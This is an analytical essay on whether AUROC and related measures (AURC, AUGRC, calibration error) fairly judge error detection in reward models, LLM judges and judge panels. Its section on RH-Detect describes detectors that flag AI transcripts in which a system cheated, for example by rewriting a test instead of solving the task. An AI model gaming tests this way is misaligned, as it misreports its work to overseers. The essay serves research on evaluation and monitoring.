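Peng and colleagues report an AUROC for the reward model itself, not for using its uncertainty to find wrong rankings. They took 948 single responses that users had received well or badly and measured whether the reward was higher for the well-received ones.

They also report a calibration error of 2.76% on RM-Bench, against 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Papers on uncertainty often report it, but it cannot replace AUROC. A reward model that ranked 78% of pairs correctly and had 78% confidence in every ranking would have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would be the same for errors and correct rankings.

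*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents UARM, a method that predicts the rating a single response would receive. The network outputs a series of quantiles instead of one number, and UARM uses them to build an interval that should contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. Pan and colleagues set the width of these intervals with held-out data, and a wide interval means high uncertainty.

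One published study measured prediction error on the 50% of test responses with the lowest uncertainty. The baseline was a model without uncertainty estimates, tested on a random 50%.

| Dataset | Mean squared error: baseline | Ensemble | UARM | R²: baseline | Ensemble | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
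| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

UARM has the best result in every row, but these numbers depend on the quality of both the uncertainty and the predictions. Each method makes its own predictions and selects its own confident half of the responses, so a method with better predictions could have the best result even if its uncertainty were useless. Comparing UARM's error on its confident half with its error on all responses would separate the two effects.

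Choosing the confident half can also make the task easier. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true ratings, so we can calculate that variance from R² and the squared error. On UltraFeedback it was about 3.4 in the random half and 1.9 in UARM's half, so UARM had selected responses with more similar ratings. From the random half to UARM's half, squared error fell by about 74%, but the unexplained share of the variance fell by only about half.

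The results show that Pan and colleagues can identify more reliable ratings. This is encouraging for error detection, but the results don't measure it or give an error rate for pairs. If UARM overrates two responses by the same amount, for example, both ratings are wrong but the ranking is still right.

Other papers on scalar reward models report different measures. *RewardUQ* compares methods by accuracy, calibration error and the share of pairs that a model ranks confidently but wrongly. Sun and colleagues report accuracy on RewardBench and average uncertainty for whole datasets. Xu and colleagues report the gain from sending uncertain pairs, rather than random ones, to a stronger judge.

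Benchmarks rank reward models on accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts one correct response and three wrong ones, and counts a success only if the correct response gets the highest reward. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the best scalar models in the results, failed on 4.2% of the safety prompts and 62.8% of the prompts with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter "u".

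Each of those failures means that the model misranked at least one of the three pairs that include the correct response, so the error rate for pairs is between a third of the failure rate and the full failure rate. That range is 1.4% to 4.2% on the safety prompts and 21% to 63% on the precise instructions. An AUROC for RewardBench 2 would be hard to interpret without the error rate in each domain.

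### Generative judges

*CAMEL* reports enough detail to calculate how well its margin finds errors at one threshold. The judge first gives a one-token verdict, and the margin is a log-ratio of probabilities for that verdict. If the margin is below 5, the judge writes a short reflection and then gives a final verdict. The threshold therefore works as an error detector for the first verdict, except that flagged verdicts go to reflection instead of a reviewer.

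For three benchmarks, *CAMEL* reports how many pairs fell below the threshold and the error rates above and below it. The other columns in this table are calculated from these figures.

| Benchmark | Error rate, all pairs | Share flagged | Precision | Residual error rate | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 8.2% | 32.7% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 75% | 29% |
| RM-Bench | 22.7% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 12.5% | 68% | 34% |
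| JudgeBench | 36.1% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 22.9% | 79% | 59% |

(The overall error rates are approximate. The main results give 9.5%, 25.2% and 34.8% for one-token verdicts on the same benchmarks.)

The margin works worst as a detector on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively correct answer to a difficult question, even though its precision is highest there. Random flagging on JudgeBench would have a precision of 36%, and the margin improves on that by a factor of only 1.2. The factor is 1.6 on RM-Bench and 2.3 on RewardBench, where precision is lowest. If the error rate falls steadily as the margin grows, the formula used for WildReward gives an AUROC of at least 0.73 on RewardBench, 0.67 on RM-Bench and 0.60 on JudgeBench.

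The judge's probabilities are far too high. A log-ratio of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for the chosen verdict, so if the probabilities were accurate, fewer than 1% of the unflagged verdicts would be wrong, but on JudgeBench almost 23% are. The margin is still somewhat informative, because verdicts below the threshold are wrong even more often.

A quarter of the errors on RewardBench and a third of those on RM-Bench were confident errors that the threshold missed. In one of them, a user asked how best to demolish an old building on their own property. One response refused to help and the other gave sensible safety guidance. The judge preferred the refusal with a log-ratio of 5.62, and still preferred it after being made to reflect. The judge also wrongly preferred a refusal to explain how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, but with a log-ratio of only 0.13. The threshold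 flagged that error, and reflection corrected it.

When forced to reflect on all its confident errors, the judge corrected 10 of 61 on RewardBench, 385 of 877 on RM-Bench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench. Finding more of these errors would therefore have limited benefit if the same model had to review them.

The appendix of *CAMEL* repeats the comparison of correct and incorrect verdicts on RewardBench and RM-Bench, with six other language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with the margin for all six, so the relationship is not specific to one model or to pairs seen in training.

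Researchers studying generative judges also often measure calibration error, and the choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusions they draw from it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of measuring a judge's confidence, including asking the judge to state it and using a linear probe, a simple model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct.

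For one judge, J1-Llama-8B, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points on RewardBench and 26.3 points on JudgeBench. The probe's error was 19.0 points on RewardBench and 13.5 on JudgeBench.

Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the pairs. Judges tend to state high confidence whatever the pair, so their confidence matches their accuracy on an easy benchmark, where they are usually right. The probe gives more cautious estimates, which are too low on easy pairs. Radharapu and colleagues also point out that a well-calibrated method may still be poor at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Their results can help set confidence levels, but they don't show which method would find more errors.

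### Panels of judges

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, report both AUROC and the error rate for panels of 5 to 17 language models. Each model chooses between two answers, and the panel makes an error when the majority's choice differs from the reference label.

Their risk score, called SCUR, starts from the probabilities that the judges give to each answer. A statistical model separates the panel's overall preference on an item from each judge's own tendencies. SCUR then combines up to three signs of trouble:

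- The panel's predicted preference is close to 50%.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their probabilities differ from what the rest of the panel would predict.
- The probabilities change when the answers swap places or the grading instructions change.

SCUR computes its score without using correct answers. Ba, Mancenido and Pan fitted the statistical model on half of each dataset, used another 30% to put the three signs on a common scale, and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with five random splits.

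The most relevant dataset is Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The majority of a 17-judge panel disagreed with the human vote on 34.3% of the pairs, and SCUR's AUROC for finding those errors was 0.696. The half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores had an error rate of 19.5%, so the other half had an error rate of about 49% and contained about 72% of the errors.

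This panel's AUROC of 0.70 is close to the maximum of about 0.74 that any panel can reach at this error rate if it does no worse than a coin flip at every level of risk. That maximum may not apply here, because the panel's error rate averages 49% across the riskier half of pairs and so may exceed 50% on the riskiest ones.

Simpler scores achieve much of SCUR's performance. The entropy of the panel's average probability, which is high when the average is near 50%, had an AUROC of 0.674 on Chatbot Arena. Counting only the panel's votes gave 0.625. Across all five datasets, SCUR had a consistent but small advantage over the entropy score, averaging 0.702 compared with 0.673.

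SCUR's advantage is larger on errors that the panel makes with confidence. When Ba and colleagues kept only the Chatbot Arena pairs on which the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 80%, SCUR had an AUROC of 0.676, while the best simpler score had 0.596. When they compared only items on which the same judges had voted the same way, so that vote counts carried no information, SCUR's average AUROC was 0.693. Some confident errors can therefore be detected from how a panel behaves, such as whether its verdicts change when the answers swap places. These tests do not establish whether a scalar reward model's confident errors can be detected in a similar way, since the order of the responses does not affect its rewards.

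The two smallest datasets give only imprecise estimates of AUROC. LLMEval² has 40 test items per split and an error rate of 21%, or about eight errors per split. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.632 then has a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.86. Ba and colleagues also note that the estimates on LLMEval² and LLMBar are more variable.

### The results side by side

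Studies of language models' own answers often report AUROC alongside accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports both for five models on seven tasks. For open questions, it asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.829 on trivia questions, where the model got 46% wrong, and 0.773 on school mathematics problems, where it got 7.5% wrong.

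These numbers are a poor guide to what is possible for preference pairs. At an error rate of 46%, a perfectly calibrated margin could reach an AUROC of only about 0.58. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so even a model's most likely answer can have a low probability of being correct. With two responses, a ranking that is probably wrong can be reversed, so the calibrated probability that the chosen ranking is right never falls below 50%.

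Comparisons within the table below need similar caution because the systems make different errors on different data, and two of the datasets for judge panels test factual correctness instead of preferences. A dash means that the source gives no error-detection AUROC, and "at least" marks a lower limit calculated from a single threshold.

| System | Data | Error rate | AUROC | Also reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
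| **Scalar reward models** | | | | |
| Ensemble, Gleave and Irving | Reddit summaries | 35–39% | – | Rank correlation with error up to 0.36 on synthetic labels; no gain from active learning |
| WildReward, Peng and colleagues | RM-Bench Normal | 22–23% | at least 0.63 | 13% error in the half with the widest margins; calibration error 2.76% |
| UARM, Pan and colleagues | HelpSteer, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF | none for pairs | – | R² of 0.54, 0.79 and 0.99 on the most confident half |
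| **Generative judge** | | | | |
| *CAMEL* | RewardBench | 8% | at least 0.73 | 3.0% error above the threshold, 19.0% below |
| *CAMEL* | RM-Bench | 23% | at least 0.67 | 12.5% above, 37.3% below |
| *CAMEL* | JudgeBench | 36% | at least 0.60 | 22.9% above, 42.9% below |
| **Judge panels** | | | | |
| SCUR, Ba and colleagues | Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3% | 0.696 | 19.5% error in the safest half |
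| SCUR | LLMBar (instruction following) | 37.1% | 0.654 | 23.8% in the safest half |
| SCUR | LLMEval² (preferences) | 21.0% | 0.632 | 16.0% in the safest half |
| SCUR | HaluEval (hallucinations) | 19.4% | 0.732 | 7.9% in the safest half |
| SCUR | MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 0.794 | 6.2% in the safest half |

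## Can AUROC look strong only because the errors are easy to spot?

Yes, it can. If a test set mixes easy and hard groups of pairs, a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising the hard group, even if it cannot tell which pairs within that group are misranked. AUROC can also be high when most errors are near-ties, which any margin-based score flags, even if the score misses the most harmful errors because their margins are wide.

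### Recognising the hard group

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pairs. The reward model misranks 2% of the 8,000 easy pairs and half of the 2,000 hard pairs. The uncertainty score is random within each group, but every hard pair scores higher than every easy pair.

There are then 160 easy errors and 1,000 hard errors, along with 7,840 easy and 1,000 hard correct rankings. AUROC compares every error with every correct ranking:

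| Misranked pair | Correct pair | Comparisons | Share the misranked pair wins | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | easy | 7,840,000 | 100% | 7,840,000 |
| hard | hard | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| easy | easy | 1,254,400 | 50% | 627,200 |
| easy | hard | 160,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 10,254,400 | 87.4% | 8,967,200 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.87, although it is 0.5 within each group. AUROC compares each misranked pair with each correctly ranked one. About 78% of these comparisons are between a hard pair and an easy one, and the misranked pair has the higher uncertainty in 98% of those. In the other 22%, both pairs come from the same group, and the misranked pair has the higher uncertainty half the time. A score with only two values, one for hard pairs and one for easy pairs, would have the same AUROC.

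Gaps this wide do occur, as between the "Chat" and "Chat Hard" pairs of RewardBench that Sun and colleagues tested.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of models that answer questions about text, sound and images. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on one part of the benchmark to over 80% on another. One method of finding wrong answers asks a model how likely an answer is to be right. With answers from all parts pooled, its AUROC was 0.698, well above the 0.650 for a score based on the model's reasoning steps. Averaging each method's AUROC over the benchmark's four parts reversed the order, with 0.656 for the first method and 0.660 for the second. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

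### Pooled and separate scores in *RH-Detect*

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) compares pooled and separate AUROCs for detectors of reward hacking. Each detector is a language model that reads a transcript and estimates the probability that an AI system cheated, for example by rewriting a test instead of solving the task. The detectors look for cheating transcripts rather than misranked pairs, but AUROC works the same way. The main test used 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets.

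| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 0.938 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 |

Qwen has a slightly higher pooled score than Gemini but a lower average. Quan and colleagues explain that pooling can raise a detector's score for separating easy positives in one dataset from easy negatives in another.

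Pooling can also lower AUROC. If a detector gives higher scores to everything in one dataset, clean transcripts from that dataset can outscore cheating transcripts from the others. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018), a paper on medical tests, states that if every group has the same share of positives and each group's ROC curve is concave, the pooled curve lies below the curve that adjusts for group. When the share of positives differs between groups, the pooled curve also reflects how well group membership alone predicts positives.

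*RH-Detect* is close to the case with equal shares, since cheating transcripts make up 46% to 52% of each dataset. A score based only on which dataset a transcript came from would have an AUROC of about 0.52, so the large inflation in the invented example could not happen here.

The gaps in the table also arise partly because the average gives two datasets, MALT and TRACE, more weight than pooling does. These datasets contain long records of AI agents using tools, and they supply 19% of the transcripts but count for a third of the average. Qwen's AUROC was 0.878 on these two datasets and 0.978 on the other four, while GPT-5 Nano's was 0.871 on these two and 0.805 on the others. The extra weight therefore lowers Qwen's result and raises GPT-5 Nano's. By a rough calculation, it explains most of Qwen's gap but only about a quarter of GPT-5 Nano's. The table is only weak evidence that pooling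 inflated the leading scores, though it is good evidence that one number can hide large differences between datasets.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a clearer case. It tests models that grade a text against a rubric, a list of criteria with a fixed set of answers for each. One of these models, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On a set of long answers to questions, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for separating its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

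That set combines three criteria. Jev was wrong on 59% of its verdicts about factual accuracy, but on only 17% to 18% of its verdicts about the other two. Among the factuality verdicts alone, the AUROC was 0.41, which is no better than chance. Someone who ignored Jev's confidence and flagged every factuality verdict would catch 70 of the 112 errors and 48 of the 246 correct verdicts. This rule has an AUROC of 0.71, so knowing the criterion was as informative as knowing Jev's confidence. (Rao and Callison-Burch singled out this criterion after seeing the results, so it may not be typical.)

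### Near-ties and confident errors

An error detector can also owe its AUROC to one type of error. Suppose a share w of the misranked pairs are near-ties, with small margins, and the rest are confident errors. Because every misranked pair takes part in the same number of comparisons, AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = w · A(near-ties) + (1 − w) · A(confident errors).

Each A is the detection rate for that type of error, meaning the chance that such an error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen, correctly ranked pair.

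Suppose 90% of the errors are near-ties with a detection rate of 0.95, and 10% are confident errors with a detection rate of 0.10. AUROC is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. If the detector gave every confident error a lower score than every correct pair, AUROC would still be 0.855. Raising the detection rate for confident errors from 0.10 to 0.30 would be a real improvement but would add only 0.02 to AUROC, which is about the size of the standard error when the test set has 200 errors.

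The two types of error may do very different amounts of harm. Reversing a near-tie does little harm if the two responses are about equally good. Greatly overrating a response does more, because optimisation tends to select such responses. Suppose each confident error does ten times as much harm as a reversed near-tie. Weighting each error by its harm then lowers the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.50.

An error with a small margin can still matter a great deal, such as when a reward model scores a dangerous answer slightly above a safe one. A developer who knows which errors are serious should weight them by seriousness instead of by margin.

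In *CAMEL*, confident errors made up between a fifth and a third of the judge's errors, depending on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues give some evidence of how many confident errors can remain after the most uncertain pairs go to a stronger judge. Their reward model ranked 44.9% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Sending the most uncertain 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 65.3%. Accuracy on those pairs would have been 78.9% if DeepSeek-R1 had judged every pair. The difference of almost 14 points must come from pairs that the uncertainty score did not flag. On easy pairs, accuracy was 93.6% with the same threshold, close to DeepSeek-R1's 94.0%.

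### Other judges repeat the confident errors

Flagging disagreements with other models might reveal confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether other judges make the same mistakes as Jev. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets that use graded scales, such as five levels of grammar in an essay. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had graded the same 84 items.

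The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96%. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that about 50% would have matched if the judges' errors were independent, based on how often each judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and correct level. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors.

They found a similar pattern for Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same kind as Jev. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. The exception was a dataset of essays by learners of English, where repeated errors were no more common than expected. The language models were still wrong on all of those items, but often chose a different wrong level.

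Twelve errors per dataset is a small sample, but an analysis of all Jev's errors gave the same result. On each dataset, the language models repeated 58% to 68% of Jev's errors overall and 81% to 93% of those in its highest confidence band.

These shared errors limit how much a second judge can help. Jev's confidence had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven datasets, so its less confident verdicts were more often wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the others to a language model. Such a system can beat the language model only where Jev is right and the language model is wrong, which was rare. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the system was at most 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and it was less accurate on six of the nine datasets in the full study.

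Some of the errors may be due to questionable labels, since 62 of the 72 confident errors on datasets with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. Grading one text on a scale also differs from ranking two responses. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about detectors based on disagreement, including reward-model ensembles. SCUR's results on confident panels suggest that other signs may reveal some of these errors.

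### When recognising hard groups is enough

A detector that only recognises hard groups can still be useful. In the invented set of 10,000 pairs, a developer who can review 2,000 pairs would use it to select the whole hard group and find 1,000 errors, compared with about 232 in 2,000 random pairs.

Another detector has an AUROC of 0.80 within each group but gives the two groups the same range of scores. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance, its 2,000 most uncertain pairs contain about 655 errors. Its pooled AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the detector that recognises groups, so the detector with the higher pooled AUROC is also the better one for this job.

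Xu and colleagues show a practical benefit of using uncertainty on RM-Bench, where accuracy without a second judge ranged from 54.2% on code to 91.2% on safety. When they sent 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 as the second judge, average accuracy was 81.9% if they chose the pairs by uncertainty and 77.1% if they chose at random. The gains were largest in the two weakest subjects. Choosing by uncertainty raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics, compared with 76.8% for random choice, and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, compared with 69.9%.

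This benefit depends on having a mix of groups to choose from. If the developer of a coding assistant has only hard coding pairs, a detector that only recognises coding pairs does not help them choose which to review. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limitation because it compares responses to a single prompt, so all the pairs share the same subject. If the hard group is easy to identify, a developer can send it for review using a simple rule, without an uncertainty score.

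### How to check

The most direct check is to calculate AUROC separately for each group, such as each subject or data source. To combine the results, a tester can compare each misranked pair only with correct pairs from its own group, then average over the misranked pairs. This gives the area under the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe defined in 2009. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for such curves, explains that each group's curve is weighted by its share of the positives, here the misranked pairs. In the invented example, the adjusted value is 0.5 because the score has no information beyond the group.

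A low AUROC within a group does not always mean that the score is bad, because the highest AUROC a calibrated margin can reach is lower where errors are common. In the invented hard group, such a margin could reach at most 0.5, which would be a clear failure in the easy group.

Another useful comparison is a group-only baseline, a score that uses information about the prompt but none about how the reward model scored the responses. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built such a baseline for a language model answering factual questions. They used a small text encoder to train a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, even though it had no access to LLaMA's internal state.

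The highest of these was on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions from different subjects. A classifier that used LLaMA's internal activations reached 0.89, only 0.06 above the question-only baseline. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the training data, the baseline fell to 0.58 and the activation-based classifier to 0.70. Much of the original score had come from learning which subjects LLaMA was bad at.

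A similar baseline for reward models needs only the error rate in each subject. On RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues' reward model misranked 45.8% of code pairs, 40.5% of mathematics pairs, 32.9% of chat pairs and 8.8% of safety pairs. If the subjects have equal weight, scoring each pair by its subject's error rate gives an AUROC of 0.67. A detector for this reward model with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be only slightly better than ranking pairs by subject. A fair test would estimate the error rates on separate pairs.

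A tester can recalculate AUROC on only the pairs with wide margins to see whether an ensemble or a distance-based score can separate correct from incorrect rankings when the reward model appears confident. This requires a large test set because confident errors are rare. *CAMEL*'s judge made 61 errors in roughly 2,000 confident verdicts on RewardBench. With those counts, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.68.

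All these tests should include the plain margin, measured on the same pairs. Suppose an ensemble has a pooled AUROC of 0.86 and the margin has 0.85. The ensemble may be finding the same near-ties with several times the compute, or it may be finding some confident errors that the margin misses while losing a few near-ties. Comparing the two scores within each group and among the wide-margin pairs would show which is happening.

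## Can AUROC compare reward models that make different errors?

Two reward models usually misrank different pairs, so their AUROCs measure success at different tasks, and a higher AUROC may only mean an easier task. For this reason, *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers should not compare error-detection AUROCs between models. It makes an exception for detecting out-of-domain data, because the items to find are the same for every model.

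### A worse model with a higher AUROC

Suppose two reward models rank the same 1,000 pairs. Both give the same 200 pairs a narrow margin and the other 800 a wide margin, and the detector flags the narrow-margin pairs. The models rank every pair the same way except for 40 narrow-margin pairs, which Model 1 ranks correctly and Model 2 misranks.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 narrow-margin pairs | 60 | 100 |
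| Errors among the 800 wide-margin pairs | 40 | 40 |
| Error rate | 10% | 14% |
| Recall | 60% | 71% |
| False-alarm rate | 15.6% | 11.6% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Model 2 has the higher AUROC but no practical advantage. If reviewers correct all 200 flagged pairs, 40 errors remain with either model. If they have time for fewer, more errors remain with Model 2. Its AUROC is higher only because its 40 extra errors are all easy to flag.

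Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) made this argument with a real image classifier in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its predictions and confidence on 10,000 test images. They then replaced the least confident correct predictions with wrong ones and kept the confidence scores the same. All figures are in percent. AURC is a combined measure, explained below, and lower is better.

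| Correct predictions made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC-error | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

AUROC rises because each change removes a correct prediction that had lower confidence than many of the errors, and adds an error that has lower confidence than nearly all the correct predictions. The damaged classifiers are not more accurate than the original at any confidence threshold. Ding and colleagues warn that ranking methods by AUROC therefore encourages researchers to sacrifice accuracy.

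A milder version of the problem has affected published results. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict a classifier's confidence. Its developers reported a higher AUROC than that of Monte Carlo dropout, a baseline that averages the classifier's probabilities over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On the combined measure AURC, where lower is better, dropout was slightly better on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053) and better by a wider margin on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

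### How often does this happen?

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested 484 published classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. If AUROC mainly favored inaccurate models, the correlation should have been clearly negative. Their 2023 update, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found the same correlation across 523 classifiers.

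They also object that the edited classifiers are artificial, because a real classifier that changed its prediction for an image would almost certainly change its confidence too. And if the editing continues until AUROC reaches 1, the classifier has higher confidence in every correct prediction than in any mistake, which they consider a real improvement.

The second objection seems wrong. On images above the threshold, the original classifier makes the same predictions as the edited one, so it is just as accurate there. Below the threshold, it still gets some images right. A user who knows the threshold would do at least as well with the original.

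The first objection is reasonable for ImageNet but weaker for reward models. If a pair's margin moves from +0.05 to −0.05, the ranking reverses but the absolute margin stays the same, and a small change in training could do that to many near-ties at once. However, the most heavily edited classifier is wrong on nearly all its least certain images, and a reward model that was wrong that often on its narrowest-margin pairs would be easy to fix by reversing its ranking of them. Model 2 misranks exactly half of its narrow-margin pairs, which is about as bad as a reward model can get before reversing those rankings would improve it.

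An overall correlation near zero also doesn't make any particular comparison fair. Within families of similar architectures, Galil and colleagues report correlations from −0.96 to 1.00. The most extreme values come from families of only four to seven models, but some larger families also have strong correlations. The more accurate models tended to have lower AUROCs among 28 versions of an architecture called XCiT (−0.68), but higher AUROCs among another 28 trained on a teacher model's outputs (0.60). Developers often choose between several sizes of the same reward model, so the correlation within a family may matter more to them than the overall one.

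For reward models, there is also reason to expect AUROC to rise with accuracy, because a perfectly calibrated margin has a higher AUROC ceiling when errors are rarer. This ceiling doesn't apply to ImageNet, where even a calibrated classifier's best guess among 1,000 classes can be wrong more than half the time. A comparison between reward models could therefore be unfair in either direction, since the less accurate model may have errors that are easier to flag, or its higher error rate may limit its AUROC. The ImageNet results show that AUROC need not be higher for less accurate models, but they don't show which effect is larger for reward models. Settling that would take error-detection AUROCs and error rates for many reward models on the same pairs, which the published tests do not provide.

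### Measuring the model and the detector together

One response is to score the reward model and its detector as a single system. Coverage is the share of pairs that the detector leaves unflagged. The risk-coverage curve plots the residual error rate against coverage, starting with only the pairs with the lowest uncertainty and ending with all pairs. The area under this curve, AURC, is the residual error rate averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

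To calculate the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a tester sorts the pairs from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first pair, the first two, the first three and so on, and averages the results. Suppose two invented reward models, K and L, each misrank three pairs out of ten. K misranks its most confident pair and its two least confident ones, at positions 1, 9 and 10. L misranks the pairs at positions 5, 7 and 8.

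AURC(K) = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 10 = 0.324

AURC(L) = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 2/7 + 3/8 + 3/9 + 3/10) / 10 = 0.166

Both models have an error rate of 30% and an AUROC of 0.67, but K's AURC is almost twice L's. About 90% of K's total comes from its most confident error, which counts in all ten averages and makes up a large share of the early ones.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for detecting failures, but three of them co-wrote a critique of it two years later. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives confident errors so much weight that it can improve when both accuracy and detection get worse. In the ten-pair example, a reward model M with errors at positions 4, 6, 7 and 8 has an AURC of 0.256, which is better than K's,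 even though M's error rate is higher (40%) and its AUROC is lower (0.625).

Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 in which one method had better accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC. The worse AURC was due to a handful of confident errors, out of 446, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Preference labels are noisier than image labels, so a few bad labels could easily change which reward model has the better AURC.

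Their alternative divides the unflagged errors by the number of all pairs instead of the number of unflagged pairs. They call this quantity the generalised risk, and the area under its curve is AUGRC. With π for the error rate,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · π(1 − π) + π²/2.

AUGRC is the share of all pairs that are misranked and go unnoticed, averaged over every review budget. Its first term comes from putting errors and correct rankings in the wrong order. The second remains even with a perfect detector, because someone who reviews only a few pairs cannot catch every error. Lower is better, and AUGRC always falls when the error rate drops or AUROC rises while the other stays fixed. K and L both score 0.115, and M scores 0.170.

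The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects published rankings of confidence scores. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable under resampling of the test data.

Excess AURC (E-AURC) is meant to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect detector would have with the same errors, which is π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) for an error rate of π. But E-AURC still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that each give the same confidence to every prediction, so neither can detect its errors and both have an AUROC of 0.5. E-AURC is 0.178 for the model with 80% accuracy and 0.318 for the model with 20% accuracy.

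The prediction rejection ratio assumes that a perfect reviewer corrects pairs in order of uncertainty. It compares how quickly the errors disappear with how quickly they would disappear in random order, on a scale where random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. When all errors count equally and the curve tracks the errors left in the whole set, the ratio equals 2 · AUROC − 1. It therefore contains no information that AUROC lacks. (Some versions use the residual error rate instead. Those are rescaled forms of E-AURC and share its faults.)

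The five measures disagree about the two reward models from the start of this section:

| Measure | Better when | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | higher | 0.722 | 0.799 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | higher | 0.444 | 0.598 |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.0502 | 0.0494 |
| AURC | lower | 0.0554 | 0.0597 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.0300 | 0.0340 |

Only AURC and AUGRC rank Model 1 first. With an error rate of 14%, Model 2 would need an AUROC of 0.83 to match Model 1's AUGRC.

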